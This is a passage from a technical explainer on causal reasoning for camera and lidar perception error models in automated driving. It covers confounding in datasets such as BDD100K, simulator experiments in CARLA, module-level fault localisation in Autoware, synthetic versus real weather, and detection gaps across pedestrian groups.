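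The overall miss rate is much less sensitive to the assumption that the sensors fail independently. In the network, the link through traffic density makes both sensors fail together only about 6% more often than they would if their failures were independent. For this system, the assumption causes little error in the total but can badly mislead engineers about what to improve.

The network can also separate the routes by which a condition acts. Dense traffic hampers sensor 2 directly and sensor 1 by causing occlusion. Gansch and colleagues attribute 82% of the effect of dense traffic to the direct route and 2% to occlusion. The rest arises when both routes act together, because the system usually fails only if both sensors do. Better handling of occlusion alone would therefore do little to reduce misses in dense traffic.

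These results are based on invented probabilities, so they show what the method can do but are not evidence of how real sensors behave. Gansch and colleagues say the next step is validation with real data.

### If the diagram is wrong

Experts may disagree about the structure or overlook part of it. *The SET Perceptual Factors Framework* (2025) notes that robotics has no unifying framework for identifying and categorising the factors that cause perception failures, so experts do not start from an agreed list. The two lidar experts left traffic density out of their first diagram. A wrong diagram can also be worse than none, because it makes a mere correlation look causal.

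Drawing the causal diagram makes disagreements easier to deal with. If two experts draw different diagrams, the developer can calculate the effect of occlusion with each. If the results are almost the same, the dispute does not matter; otherwise, the developer knows which arrow to investigate. A developer who gives every condition to a neural network and uses it to predict the effect of changing the rain also makes causal assumptions, but nobody can see or object to them.

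Developers can use recorded data to find some mistakes in a diagram, because every missing arrow implies an independence they can test. The lidar diagram has no direct arrow from weather to misses, so the miss rate for objects with the same truncation, occlusion and reflection should be the same in all weather. If it is higher in rain, perhaps because raindrops scatter the laser pulses, the diagram needs another arrow.

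In Neurohr's diagram with the perception names, road type and weather should be unrelated. They would be related in the data from the invented June and November campaigns, so the developer would have to add the collection plan to the diagram as a common cause. This correction would not change the advice here, since adjusting for traffic density together with either road type or weather would still be enough.

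The two adjustment sets should give the same effect of occlusion, apart from sampling error, so comparing their estimates provides another check. Koopmann and colleagues suggest this comparison for simulators. If the estimated effect depends on which valid set the tester uses, the simulator probably does not reproduce the causal structure correctly.

All these tests need a lot of data. With 12 objects for each combination of conditions, a developer could easily miss a real dependence. Repeated video frames cause the opposite problem by making chance differences look significant.

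For confounders that nobody recorded, a developer can use sensitivity analysis, which asks how strong a hidden variable would have to be to change the conclusion. Suppose that heavy occlusion appears to add 20 percentage points to the miss rate after adjustment for distance and traffic density. Nobody recorded whether the objects were in shade. If shade adds the same amount to the miss rate at every level of occlusion, the resulting bias is

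effect of shade on the miss rate × difference in how common shade is

If shade adds 25 points and is 40 points more common among heavily occluded objects, the bias is 0.25 × 0.40, or 10 points, and half of the apparent effect remains. Shade would have to add 50 points to account for the whole apparent effect, and an engineer who knows the detector can judge whether that is plausible.

Developers can't determine the direction of an arrow from sensitivity analysis, and often can't from independence tests either. The three structures for traffic density, occlusion and misses imply the same independence, so a test for it can't distinguish between them. The order of events may reveal the direction, for example if a video shows that cars became hidden only after a queue had formed. Otherwise someone has to add vehicles to a scene, change nothing else, and count the misses.

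## Changing one condition while holding the rest fixed

A simulator makes this experiment easy. The tester replays the same street with the same pedestrians, light and camera position, and changes only the number of vehicles. If the miss rate rises by 12 percentage points, the added vehicles caused the rise. If it doesn't change, blind corners, narrow streets or something else must explain the difference in the recordings.

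The experiment works because the tester sets the traffic density. In a causal diagram, setting a condition by hand removes every arrow that points to it, so no back-door path can begin there. The tester doesn't need a correct diagram or labels for the other conditions, because all of them, including any that nobody has thought of, are the same in both runs. Driving the same route twice keeps them only roughly the same, because the traffic changes. The simulator also gives the position of every object, even in fog too thick for a human to annotate.

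*SimD3* (2026) is a synthetic dataset for detecting drones. Its fog and snow scenes reuse the flight paths, birds and cameras of its clear scenes, so the versions of a scene differ only in the weather.

Such pairs also make small effects easier to measure. Suppose a detector misses 100 of 1,000 objects in clear weather and 130 of 1,000 in fog. If the two sets of objects were unrelated, the 95% margin of error around the difference of 3 percentage points would be about 2.8 points. If they are the same objects, and the detector misses 32 only in fog and 2 only in clear weather, the margin shrinks to about 1.1 points, because the 966 objects with the same result in both runs contribute almost no uncertainty.

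### Matching similar pedestrians

Simulated data can still be confounded. If the software scatters pedestrians around a town, some types may appear farther away or behind more obstacles than others. Gannamaneni, Mock and Akila (2023), in *Assessing Systematic Weaknesses of DNNs using Counterfactuals*, addressed this problem using 7,394 images from one town in the CARLA simulator. They trained a network on the images to classify every pixel, for example as road or pedestrian. They then scored how well the area it marked for each pedestrian overlapped the true one, which gave 24,424 scores between 0 and 1.

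CARLA builds its pedestrians from a stock of ready-made 3D characters. The network scored highest on characters 4, 8, 24 and 26 and lowest on 9 and 23. The direct experiment would be to put character 26 exactly where character 9 had stood and render the image again. The team considered this too expensive for so many cases, so they looked for similar pedestrians in the existing images:

1. Describe each pedestrian by distance, visible share, number of pixels, area of the surrounding rectangle and position of its left edge.
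2. Rescale each of these five properties to run from 0 to 1.
3. For each pedestrian of the rarer character, find the most similar pedestrian of the other character.
4. Discard pairs more than 0.2 apart and average the score differences of the rest.

| Characters compared | Gap between averages | Gap between similar pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 9 | 0.163 | 0.009 |
| 8 and 9 | 0.156 | 0.051 |
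| 24 and 9 | 0.174 | 0.023 |
| 26 and 9 | 0.183 | −0.027 |
| 4 and 23 | 0.183 | 0.222 |
| 8 and 23 | 0.176 | 0.238 |
| 24 and 23 | 0.193 | 0.221 |
| 26 and 23 | 0.203 | 0.240 |

On average, the network scored 0.183 higher on character 26 than on character 9. But it averaged only 0.377 on the character 26 pedestrians that most resembled character 9 pedestrians, compared with 0.616 on the rest. The network therefore also does badly on character 26 in the situations where character 9 tends to appear. Among similar pedestrians, it even scores slightly higher on character 9, so adding more training images of character 9 would probably be a waste of effort.

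Character 23's average is only 0.02 below character 9's, but its gaps grow when Gannamaneni and colleagues compare similar pedestrians, so the character itself seems to be the problem. It appears about half as often as character 26 in the training data, and the team suggests that more images of it could help.

The method narrows the search for what makes character 9's situations difficult, but it doesn't identify the cause. Character 9 pedestrians that resembled a character 8 pedestrian scored 0.509 and the others scored 0.391, so a developer can look for what the others have in common.

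The matching covers only the five recorded properties, and it is fairly loose. Two matched pedestrians who are otherwise alike could still differ by up to about 20 m in their distance from the vehicle. The number of pixels may also be a mediator. If character 9 were a child, its small size would be one way the character affects the score, and matching on the number of pixels would remove that effect. The small gap would then show only that the network marks children as well as it marks adults who look equally small.

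The team also left out pedestrians whom the network had missed completely, and scored the network on its training images. The results are therefore weak evidence of how often it would miss each character on a new street.

### A stop sign in 972 conditions

For *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, a team from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology changed the conditions themselves. In CARLA, a vehicle approaches a stop sign at a constant 30 miles per hour along the same straight road. The team varied six conditions:

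| Condition | Settings |
|---|---|
| Cloudiness | 0%, 33%, 67% |
| Precipitation | 0%, 33%, 67% |
| Fog density | 0%, 33%, 67% |
| Compass direction of the sun | 0°, 120°, 240° |
| Height of the sun | −10°, 23°, 57° |
| Obstruction | none, low, moderate, high |

The first set of 972 runs (3⁵ × 4) covered every combination of conditions. A parked ambulance provided the low and moderate obstructions. The high obstruction was a fire engine behind the sign, which made the sign hard to pick out. A second set of 1,056 runs used more extreme weather and added obstacles such as trees, poles and graffiti.

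Five detectors trained on the same photographs estimated the probability that each image contained a stop sign. The team set estimates below 0.20 to zero, then calculated the mean of the five and their standard deviation, which measures disagreement. If two detectors return 0.9 and three return zero, the mean is 0.36 and the standard deviation is 0.44. If all five miss the sign, both are zero, so low disagreement is reassuring only when the mean is high.

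The vehicle passed the test if the mean reached 0.75 before the vehicle came within 25.55 m of the sign, the distance it needs to stop on a dry road. The team used the same distance in the rain, although their formula gives about 51 m for wet asphalt. A vehicle that barely passed in the rain could therefore stop past the sign on a real wet road.

Fog density and the height of the sun had the greatest effect. Each combination of fog and obstruction covers 81 runs with the same mix of sun, cloud and rain, so none of these can confound the comparison. As fog density rose from 0% to 67%, detection became less reliable at every level of obstruction. Disagreement was greatest when fog was densest and the sun was 10° below the horizon. The team attributes this to poor light, and suggests that heavy cloud could have a similar effect.

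This ranking could have been different with other ranges of lighting and rain. Lighting ranged from night to a sun well above the horizon, whereas rain stopped at two thirds of CARLA's scale. The team illustrated the ranking with results from YOLOv8 and reported similar trends for the other detectors.

Good weather did not guarantee success. In run 117, the sky was clear and the sun stood at 23°, but the ambulance hid part of the sign. At 25.55 m, the mean was practically zero. It passed 0.75 only within 13.55 m, by which point a vehicle with a one-second reaction time would stop about 12 m too late. The paper describes three more runs with the same ambulance:

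| Weather | Distance at which the mean reached 0.75 |
|---|---|
| Clear day | 13.55 m |
| Night, heavy rain | about 12.5 m |
| Day, heavy rain, some cloud | 11–12 m |
| Night, cloud, moderate rain and fog | 11–12 m |

In clear weather with no obstruction, the mean passed 0.75 well before 25.55 m. The ambulance alone therefore delayed recognition by more than 12 m, and bad weather added at most about 2.5 m. The team chose these runs as illustrations, so they may not be typical, but they suggest that weather matters less when an obstacle already prevents early recognition.

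The team also drove a real car towards a stop sign while a person partly blocked the sign. At 10 miles per hour, the mean fell from about 0.85 to 0.15 when the sign was 10 m away, then recovered. At 25 miles per hour, all five detectors missed the sign until the car was within its stopping distance of 19 m. These drives support the simulated findings about obstruction, but they did not vary the fog or the height of the sun.

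### Why single changes can miss the worst cases

The team could have tested each condition separately with only 14 runs, one in clear weather without obstruction and 13 that each made a single change. But those runs would not have shown how the conditions interact.

Suppose a detector misses 4% of signs on a clear day, 10% on a foggy day and 14% on a clear night. Fog adds 6 points and darkness adds 10, so a tester who has only these results would expect a miss rate of 20% on a foggy night. If the actual rate is 45%, the interaction is

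45 − 10 − 14 + 4 = 25 percentage points

Repeating the single changes a thousand times would not uncover these 25 points. A factorial design, which tests the combinations as well, would.

A factorial design also gets more information from each run. If the tester divides 400 runs equally among the four combinations, all 400 can be used both to compare fog with clear weather and to compare night with day, with 200 runs on each side. If the tester changed only one condition at a time, there would be three groups of about 133 runs, and each comparison would use only two of them. The average effect of fog in the factorial design is 18.5 points, the average of 6 points by day and 31 at night.

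The drawback is that each added condition multiplies the number of runs. A seventh condition with three settings would triple them from 972 to 2,916. The team calls this a fundamental limitation of its design and suggests random sampling, or a search that concentrates on conditions where the detectors are already unstable.

Testers can also run a carefully chosen fraction of the combinations, but this can bring confounding back. For rain, darkness and occlusion, they might run four of the eight combinations: each condition alone, and all three together. They would then estimate the effect of occlusion by comparing the two runs that include it with the two that don't. But rain and darkness are both present or both absent in each run with occlusion, while only one of them is present in each run without it. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of occlusion with the interaction between rain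 and darkness. Statisticians call this aliasing. It is acceptable if the testers have good reason to think the interaction is small, but that is doubtful for rain and darkness because both make objects harder to see.

### Correcting one software module at a time

A tester can also intervene inside the perception system. When Redford and colleagues rerun a failed scenario on the ground truth, they replace the system's entire output. In *Interventional Root Cause Analysis of Failures in Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception Systems*, presented at a security conference in 2025, Wang, Zhou and colleagues replace the output of individual modules.

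They tested the method on Autoware, open-source driving software that combines several camera and lidar modules. When the system misses an object, the method replaces a suspected module's output with the correct values from the simulator and runs the scene again. If the object now appears in the final list, the fault lies in that module or in the modules that feed it. The method first rules out branches of the software where correcting the output makes no difference, then repeatedly halves the remaining chain until it finds the faulty modules. For real faults, this took about three interventions and five minutes on average.

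Wang and colleagues report an F1 score of 95.39% on seven groups of real faults from Autoware's public issue list. The F1 score combines the share of blamed modules that were at fault with the share of faulty modules that the method found. With several artificial faults at once, the score was 88.59%.

The system may miss an object because several branches of the software fail, and repairing any one of them may be enough to detect it. A missed object can therefore have several correct explanations, and the team calculated the 95.39% by comparing each answer with the one it matched best. When they required the faulty modules from all branches, the score for the combined camera and lidar system fell from 97.47% to 78.32%. The method is therefore better at finding one repair than at listing every faulty module.

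In a road test, Autoware missed a pedestrian standing close to a parked car about 13 m ahead. Correcting the module that groups lidar points into objects let Autoware detect the pedestrian, which shows that this module had failed. To find out whether Autoware would have detected the pedestrian farther from the parked car, however, the tester has to move the pedestrian.

A developer could use both kinds of intervention to work out how rain causes misses. If rain adds 10 percentage points to the miss rate in a simulator, but only 3 when the camera detector's output is corrected, 7 of the 10 points depend on the camera detector. Better lidar software might do little to reduce those 7 points unless it could compensate for the camera detector's errors.

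### When simulated weather differs from real weather

Adding fog in CARLA measures how a detector responds to CARLA's simulated fog. The detector may respond quite differently to real fog, and more runs will not reduce this difference. This is the main objection to using simulated experiments for perception error models.

Some results from simulated data reflect the simulator's assumptions. *FogDrive* (2026), a synthetic driving dataset with three calibrated fog densities, degrades the camera and lidar data but deliberately leaves radar unchanged. Sensor comparisons that use it will show no effect of fog on radar because the designers assumed there was none. The paper advises users to check any result against real measurements before applying it to real fog.

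A single setting can also change several physical conditions. In CARLA, raising precipitation adds falling rain, puddles and drops on the camera. If a real car's camera sits behind a wiper, the simulated effect may be too large. The stop-sign team also notes that CARLA's weather is simplified, and that its images are not photorealistic and stay sharp at speeds where a real camera's would blur.

In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) took segmentation networks trained on ordinary street images and tested them on images with artificial filters and on ACDC's real images of bad weather and darkness. They then calculated how closely the two sets of scores were correlated.

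| Artificial filter | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 filters | All ACDC conditions | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Networks' performance in artificial snow predicted their performance in real snow well, but performance in artificial fog explained only about 12% of the variation between networks in real fog. The frost filter predicted performance in real fog better than the fog filter did, so a filter may not test the weakness its name suggests.

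Even the high correlations are weaker evidence than they seem. A better network will tend to score higher on every kind of image, which produces a correlation even if the filter looks nothing like real conditions. The correlation also doesn't measure the size of the effect. If artificial snow lowered every network's score by 5 points and real snow lowered it by 30, the correlation could still be perfect, but an error model based on the filter would greatly underestimate the errors. Agnihotri and colleagues tested image filters, not simulators. Simulators may do better because they have the distance to each object and can make fog thicken with distance.

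Weather chambers and test tracks avoid artificial images by spraying real water in front of real sensors, but the rainfall they produce can fall short of the nominal setting. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (Xia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that a setting of 50 mm of rain per hour produced only about 31 mm at CARISSMA, a German test site, and a setting of 175 mm produced about 139 mm at PAVIN, a French facility. The rain can also be uneven, with peaks beneath the nozzles.

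An experiment meant to vary only the amount of rain can change other conditions too. In one such experiment that Xia and colleagues describe, the number of lidar points returned from a target fell as artificial rain grew heavier, then partly recovered at 120 mm per hour. The experimenters attributed the recovery to a different arrangement of nozzles, which altered the size of the drops and the spray pattern. Because the nozzles changed along with the amount of rain, they confounded the result.

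Xia and colleagues propose describing artificial rain by its resemblance to real rain. They measured the size and speed of drops at 45 points in an area of 2.4 by 7.2 m and compared them with about 10,000 samples of natural rain. They also checked whether lidar returns from a target matched those in 728 samples recorded in real rain. The two paths they recommend for tests corresponded to natural rainfall of 11.5 and 8.3 mm per hour. Although both paths lie within the same small area, only the 11.5 mm path would count as heavy rain under the German definition.

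Paired real images, such as those in ACDC, provide another check. The developer can recreate some of the real scenes in the simulator and compare the weather's effect in each. Suppose rain raises the miss rate from 5% to 12% in the simulator and from 9% to 13% on the real road. The simulator's miss rate in rain is nearly right, but its increase due to rain is 7 points instead of 4. Comparing only rainy images would not reveal this error, which arises because the simulator's clear scenes are too easy.

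If the simulated and real effects agree, the developer has better grounds for using the simulator where real pairs are scarce. But agreement for rain by day does not validate the simulator for rain at night, because it may get the separate effects of rain and darkness right and their interaction wrong. The developer should therefore reserve some real recordings for the combinations that appear most dangerous in simulation.

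## How much confounding the safety datasets in use contain

Public driving datasets contain very few recordings of some dangerous combinations of conditions, and this is often hard to see because papers usually report the share of each condition separately. For example, the dataset in *Where, What, Why* (2025), a paper on predicting where drivers look, is 66.66% sunny, 12.26% rainy and 0.11% foggy, and 12.76% of it comes from night drives. If fog were as common by night as by day, foggy nights would make up about one sample in 7,000. But readers cannot tell from separate shares whether fog and darkness occurred together, or whether most of the rain fell on highways. They would need a cross-tabulation, which counts the samples for every combination.

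### Weather and darkness in BDD100K

*BDD100K* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2018) describes one of the most widely used driving datasets. Tens of thousands of drivers uploaded its 100,000 video clips of 40 seconds each, from more than 50,000 rides in New York, the San Francisco Bay Area and other parts of the United States. Annotators labelled one frame per clip with the weather, the type of road and the time of day.

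In *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling*, Becker, Weiss and Hübner (2026) counted the combinations in the 69,863 labelled training images. The table omits images taken at dawn or dusk and images with missing labels.

| Weather label | Day | Night | Night share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 12,454 | 22,884 | 65% |
| Partly cloudy | 4,262 | 49 | 1% |
| Overcast | 7,551 | 72 | 1% |
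| Rainy | 2,522 | 2,208 | 47% |
| Snowy | 2,862 | 2,249 | 44% |
| Foggy | 48 | 67 | 58% |

Clouds do not disappear after sunset, so the near-absence of overcast nights probably comes from the labelling. Annotators cannot see clouds in a black sky, and may have chosen "clear" whenever they saw no rain, snow or fog. "Clear" would then mean a blue sky by day and almost any dry weather at night.

This can mislead a developer who compares weather labels without separating day from night. Suppose a detector misses 10% of objects by day and 20% at night, whatever the weather, and every image contains the same number of objects. The detector would miss 16.5% of objects in clear weather, 14.7% in rain and 10.1% under an overcast sky. Rain would appear to improve detection, as in the invented June and November campaigns. Even if rain added 1.5 percentage points to the miss rate both by day and at night,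 clear weather would still look worse.

Another 8,119 images have no weather label, and 87% of these are daytime. Discarding the unlabeled images raises the share of night images from 40% to 45%, so even routine data cleaning changes the mix of conditions.

### Fewer pedestrians at night

Becker and colleagues also counted the people and vehicles in their training data for six settings. "People" includes riders, and the pixel heights refer to images shrunk to half their original size for the detector.

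| Setting | Images | People per image | Vehicles per image | People under 32 pixels tall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City, day | 17,467 | 2.9 | 11.9 | 63% |
| City, night | 14,858 | 1.0 | 9.9 | 57% |
| Highway, day | 6,978 | 0.3 | 11.0 | 73% |
| Highway, night | 5,393 | 0.1 | 7.8 | 63% |
| Residential, day | 4,372 | 0.6 | 12.7 | 63% |
| Residential, night | 1,321 | 0.2 | 11.7 | 45% |

The average night image of a city street contains about a third as many people as the average daytime image, but more than four fifths as many vehicles. People make up 19% of the objects in the daytime city images and 9% in the night ones. If a detector misses people more often than cars, its miss rate over all objects will therefore understate how much darkness harms detection.

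Separating people from vehicles does not fully solve the problem, because people also tend to appear larger in the night images. This may be because darkness, like fog, hid distant pedestrians from the annotators as well as the detector. If so, the recorded miss rates would again understate the effect of darkness.

Becker and colleagues ran an unmodified detector on the images and measured how much its results for vehicles differed between settings, counting both missed objects and false alarms at every confidence threshold. Clear, rainy and snowy nights differed from clear days by 1.77 to 2.36 on their scale. Cloudy, rainy and snowy days differed from clear days by only 0.41 to 0.50, about the same as the largest difference between two samples of the same setting (0.44). Road type also mattered. In a separate daytime comparison, city streets differed from highways by 1.14, with a noise level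 of 0.29.

For this detector, the change from city to highway has an easily measured effect, while the effect of daytime rain is barely visible. A developer who compares rainy and dry images could easily measure a difference in roads instead. Becker and colleagues name scene composition as a confounder in their results, because the settings differ in the size and density of objects as well as in image quality. The weather labels also do not distinguish drizzle from a downpour, so the comparison may hide an effect of heavy rain.

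In the training set of the Waymo Open Dataset, recorded in San Francisco, Mountain View and Phoenix, 646 of the 798 driving segments are from daytime, 79 from night and 73 from dawn or dusk. The nuScenes dataset comes from Boston and Singapore, so the side of the road cars drive on, the vegetation and the climate change together between its two cities. Fleet policy can create further correlations. If a company keeps its cars in the depot during storms, its "rain" label covers only the milder rain in which they drove.

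### Pedestrians whom detectors miss more often

Researchers have looked for similar distortions in comparisons between groups of people. In *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (2019), Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern labelled pedestrians in BDD100K as lighter- or darker-skinned and found that detectors performed worse on the darker-skinned group. They concluded that neither time of day nor occlusion explained the gap. In *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019), Brandão found that all 24 detection methods he tested missed children more often than adults, but the differences between men and women were not statistically significant.

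Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested eight more recent detectors on four sets of street images in *Bias Behind the Wheel*. The miss rate was 20.14 percentage points higher for children than for adults. It differed by only 1.19 points between women and men and by 0.44 points between darker- and lighter-skinned people, although an earlier version of the paper was titled *Dark-skin individuals are at more risk on the street*. The skin-tone result is based on 3,513 labels from BDD100K alone, while the age result is based on 20,115 labels from all four sets.

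Li and colleagues restricted their labels to pedestrians who were at least 50 pixels tall and hardly occluded, so heavy occlusion cannot explain the gap for children. Apparent size is harder to rule out. In a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a person of height H at distance z appears 1,000 × H/z pixels tall. An adult of 1.75 m reaches the 50-pixel limit at 35 m, and a child of 1.10 m reaches it at 22 m. The restriction therefore excludes such children between 22 and 35 m away but keeps adults at the same distances. Among the pedestrians who remain, an adult still appears larger than a child at the same distance.

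Apparent size is partly a mediator here, as it may be for the simulated pedestrians in CARLA. A developer who wants the miss rate for children 20 m ahead should therefore adjust for distance but not for pixel height. A developer who suspects that the training data contain too few children should instead compare children and adults of equal pixel height.

Li and colleagues found that the detectors missed a higher proportion of women than men at night, but not during the day. Two of their image sets, one from day and one from night, belong to the same European collection, which makes differences between cities a less likely explanation. But the women and men may have differed in the color of their clothes or their distance from a streetlight, so the result does not show that darkness itself affects the detection of women and men differently.

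*Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (2024) reports the reverse of the 2019 result on skin tone. The researchers kept only images in which every annotation had the same skin-tone label, and the model did better on darker-skinned people by every measure except its confidence in correct detections. The disagreement suggests that the direction of the gap can depend on the images and on how researchers select them. The team also tested gender and body size in the CARLA simulator, but left out skin tone because they had only one simulated person for each tone, so any difference could have come from clothes or build.

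The largest recent study, *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025), compared miss rates across postures, using eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians from 31 European cities. Miss rates were higher for people with parallel legs, people with straight elbows and people seen from the side. To check whether pedestrian size explained these differences, the researchers repeated their comparisons on pedestrians at least 110 pixels tall, about half of the total.

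This check does not separate the postures from one another. The researchers calculated the leg label from the positions of the joints in the image, where the legs of someone walking towards the camera can look parallel. The direction a person faces can therefore affect both the leg label and the chance of detection. A fair comparison of leg positions would need people facing the same way.

The occlusion results have a similar problem. Cascade R-CNN, the most accurate of the eight detectors, had an overall miss rate of 5.63% at a confidence threshold of 0.25. Its miss rate was 6.8 percentage points higher when the right knee was hidden than when it was visible, and 5.2 points higher for the right shoulder. But a parked car that hides a knee usually also hides the ankles, and a person in a crowd may have many hidden joints. Comparing one joint at a time therefore attributes the combined effect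 of all the hidden joints to each one. Misses are more strongly associated with hidden legs than with hidden shoulders, but these comparisons cannot isolate the effect of a hidden knee.

### Generating labels that nobody recorded

Most datasets have no labels for clothing, age or posture, and adding them by hand is expensive. Software can generate labels, but not always reliably. When Yu and colleagues trained a network to recognise the weather and type of road in BDD100K images, its average accuracy was only about 50 to 60%.

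Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, developed a way to use imperfect labels. It works as follows for pedestrians:

1. Experts choose the conditions, such as clothing colour, age and blur.
2. CLIP, a network that matches images with text, assigns each cropped pedestrian the description that fits best.
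3. People check 60 crops for each label to estimate how often it is right.
4. The software corrects the error rates for wrong labels.
5. A search algorithm called SliceLine looks for single conditions and pairs with unusually high error rates.

The team first removed small pedestrians, which are hard for both CLIP and human annotators to label. Size also affects detection so strongly that it would have dominated the search.

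Wrong labels make two groups look more alike than they are. As an invented example, suppose a detector misses 30% of pedestrians in dark clothes and 10% of those in bright clothes, and 80% of each label's uses are correct. The group labelled "dark" then has a miss rate of 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 10% = 26%, and the group labelled "bright" has one of 14%. With q₁ and q₂ for the shares of correct "dark" and "bright" labels, and e₁ and e₂ for the observed miss rates, the correction is

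true rate for dark clothes = [q₂e₁ − (1 − q₁)e₂] / (q₁ + q₂ − 1)

which gives (0.8 × 26% − 0.2 × 14%)/0.6 = 30%.

The formula assumes that the detector's mistakes are unrelated to CLIP's. This is doubtful for pedestrians in shadow, who are hard for both. Gannamaneni and colleagues report that the assumption did not always hold in their experiments, but they left out the terms that would account for the dependence because estimating them takes too much human work.

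One test of the correction used celebrity portraits that already had human labels. An image classifier failed to recognise a person in 69% of the portraits of women wearing hats. CLIP's labels gave an estimated failure rate of 38%, which the correction raised to 61%. For people with hats and no beards, however, the correction overshot, raising the estimate from 33% to 69% when the true rate was 51%.

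The team then examined three networks on real road and rail images. They counted an error when a network's output overlapped too little with the actual pedestrian in the image.

| Dataset | Average error rate | Group with the highest rate | Corrected rate in that group |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDD100K | 5.7% | not blurry, occluded | 22.1% |
| Cityscapes (German streets) | 1.5% | adult, dark skin | 10.5% |
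| RailSem19 (rail scenes) | 64.4% | young, dark skin | 100% |

The BDD100K result is the least convincing. All five of the worst groups include the label "not blurry", although there is no obvious reason why a detector should miss sharp pedestrians more often. When people checked the labels, "not blurry" was right only about 48% of the time and "blurry" about 71%. The correction divides any observed difference between the two groups by 0.48 + 0.71 − 1 = 0.19, which makes it more than five times larger. With only 60 checked crops per label, that factor could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 10, so a small chance difference could have become the main finding. The occlusion result is more credible because the occlusion label came with the dataset.

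In Cityscapes, all five of the worst groups include the label "dark skin", which was right for only 55% of the checked crops. Pedestrians with this label make up 13% of those in the analysis. Li and colleagues found so few dark-skinned people in a different set of German street images that they did not label skin tone there. CLIP may often have applied the label to people standing in shade, who are also harder to detect. Shade would then be a confounder, and a developer who added images of dark-skinned people in bright sunshine might see little improvement. A real skin-tone gap in detection may also exist, but these labels cannot separate it from the effect of lighting.

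The 100% error rate in the rail data also needs caution. Gannamaneni and colleagues report that the group's error rate was 46 points above the average, which would make it 110%. Apparently the correction produced this impossible value and they capped it at 100%. The wider group labelled "young" had a corrected error rate of 86.6%, but the label was right for only 42% of the checked crops.

Such a search helps engineers decide where to look. Gannamaneni and colleagues acknowledge that a weak group may reflect correlation instead of causation, and suggest then analysing root causes, for example with their earlier method of matching similar pedestrians. An engineer could also have people relabel the worst groups, which would take far less work than labelling the whole dataset.

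### Matching crashes

Crash records combine perception errors with the responses of the planner and other drivers. In *A Matched Case-Control Analysis of Autonomous vs Human-Driven Vehicle Accidents* (2024), Abdel-Aty and Ding compared crashes of vehicles with automated driving functions with similar crashes of human-driven vehicles. They reported lower risks for the automated vehicles in most situations, but 5.25 times the odds of a crash at dawn or dusk and 1.98 times the odds when turning. Matching can remove differences in recorded conditions, such as the weather or type of road, but not differences in unrecorded conditions or in which crashes get reported. For example, companies that test automated vehicles may have to report minor collisions that human drivers never report to the police.

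Crash records also leave out the drives that ended safely. Suppose automated and human-driven vehicles are equally safe at all hours, but automated vehicles cover 20% of their miles at dawn or dusk and human drivers only 5%. The odds that a crash happened at dawn or dusk are 0.20/0.80 for automated vehicles and 0.05/0.95 for human drivers, a ratio of 4.75. A difference in schedules alone could therefore produce a ratio close to the reported one. To find out whether low light is more dangerous for automated vehicles, researchers need to know how many miles each group drove in that light.

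### Whether large fleets dilute the links

A company with a large fleet might argue that these problems are limited to small datasets. With only two recording campaigns, one can easily take place in the city in dry weather and the other in the country in rain, by chance or for convenience. With thousands of drivers choosing their own routes and times, such coincidences should cancel out. If the rides are independent, the typical chance correlation between two conditions is about 1/√n for n rides, or less than 0.005 for 50,000 rides.

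BDD100K partly supports this argument. Among its day and night images, 46% of those from city streets and 44% of those from highways were taken at night, so darkness can hardly confound a comparison between city streets and highways. Rain and snow are also almost equally common by day and at night. The clips come from many rides, which avoids most of the repetition in the roundabout data.

Varied data also helps to train detectors. Yu and colleagues trained the same detector on three sets of 30,000 images. On non-daytime images, it scored 26.0 after training on a random mixture, 25.3 after training only on non-daytime images and 23.6 after training only on daytime images. On daytime images, it scored 29.5 after training on the mixture, slightly below the 30.6 it scored after training only on daytime images. But a developer can still blame the wrong condition for a detector's errors, even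 if the detector works in more conditions.

Collecting data from more drivers does not remove correlations that come from the world or from the labels. Only 24% of the residential images were taken at night, roughly half the share on city streets and highways. Pedestrians go home in the evening, and annotators cannot see clouds in the dark to label them.

A large fleet provides enough data to adjust for many of these links. BDD100K has more than 2,000 rainy images each from day and night, so a developer can separate the effects of rain and darkness. But it has only 67 foggy night images among nearly 70,000, too few to do the same for fog. At that rate, collecting 1,000 would take about a million images in total. Sending cars out when fog is forecast would be much cheaper, but it would tie fog to particular places and seasons unless the team also drove the same routes on clear nights in the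 same weeks.

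## What testing on a different kind of road reveals

Redford and colleagues trained their error model on footage of a single roundabout. In one sentence of their application, they suggest testing such a model on highway scenes, but they report no result. Engineers call this kind of test, which uses data from a setting absent from the training data, out-of-domain evaluation.

Testing a model on a different kind of road can expose confounding because one condition predicts another's effect only while the two occur together. For example, a model that attributes the effect of dark trees to distance may predict misses well at the roundabout but not on a highway through open fields.

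A test of this kind does not always need new recordings. Hanselmann and colleagues scored EMPERROR, their neural network error model, on the official nuScenes validation split and reported one set of figures for the whole split. Since nuScenes contains recordings from Boston and Singapore, they could also have trained the model on one city and tested it on the other.

### From the roundabout to the highway

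The distances that matter on a highway are longer. With a one-second reaction time and braking at 7 m/s², a vehicle needs about 15 m to stop from 20 miles per hour and about 100 m from 70. The counts that Redford and colleagues give for different depths, meaning distances straight ahead of the camera, show how much this affects misses:

| Depth | Share of object instances | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
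| Under 20 m | 14% | 9% |
| 20–50 m | 35% | 36% |
| Over 50 m | 51% | 79% |

If 5% of the objects on a highway were under 20 m away, 20% were at 20–50 m and 75% were farther away, these same miss rates would give an overall rate of 67%, compared with 54% at the roundabout. The detector would appear to do worse even though it had not changed.

Speed affects how long errors last. In the Markov model from the roundabout, an object missed in one frame has a 98% chance of being missed in the next, but that figure depends on how quickly the scene changed at roundabout speeds. On a highway, a car ahead may stay at the same distance for a minute, so a miss could last much longer. Misses of a broken-down car on the hard shoulder may be shorter, because the test vehicle passes it within seconds.

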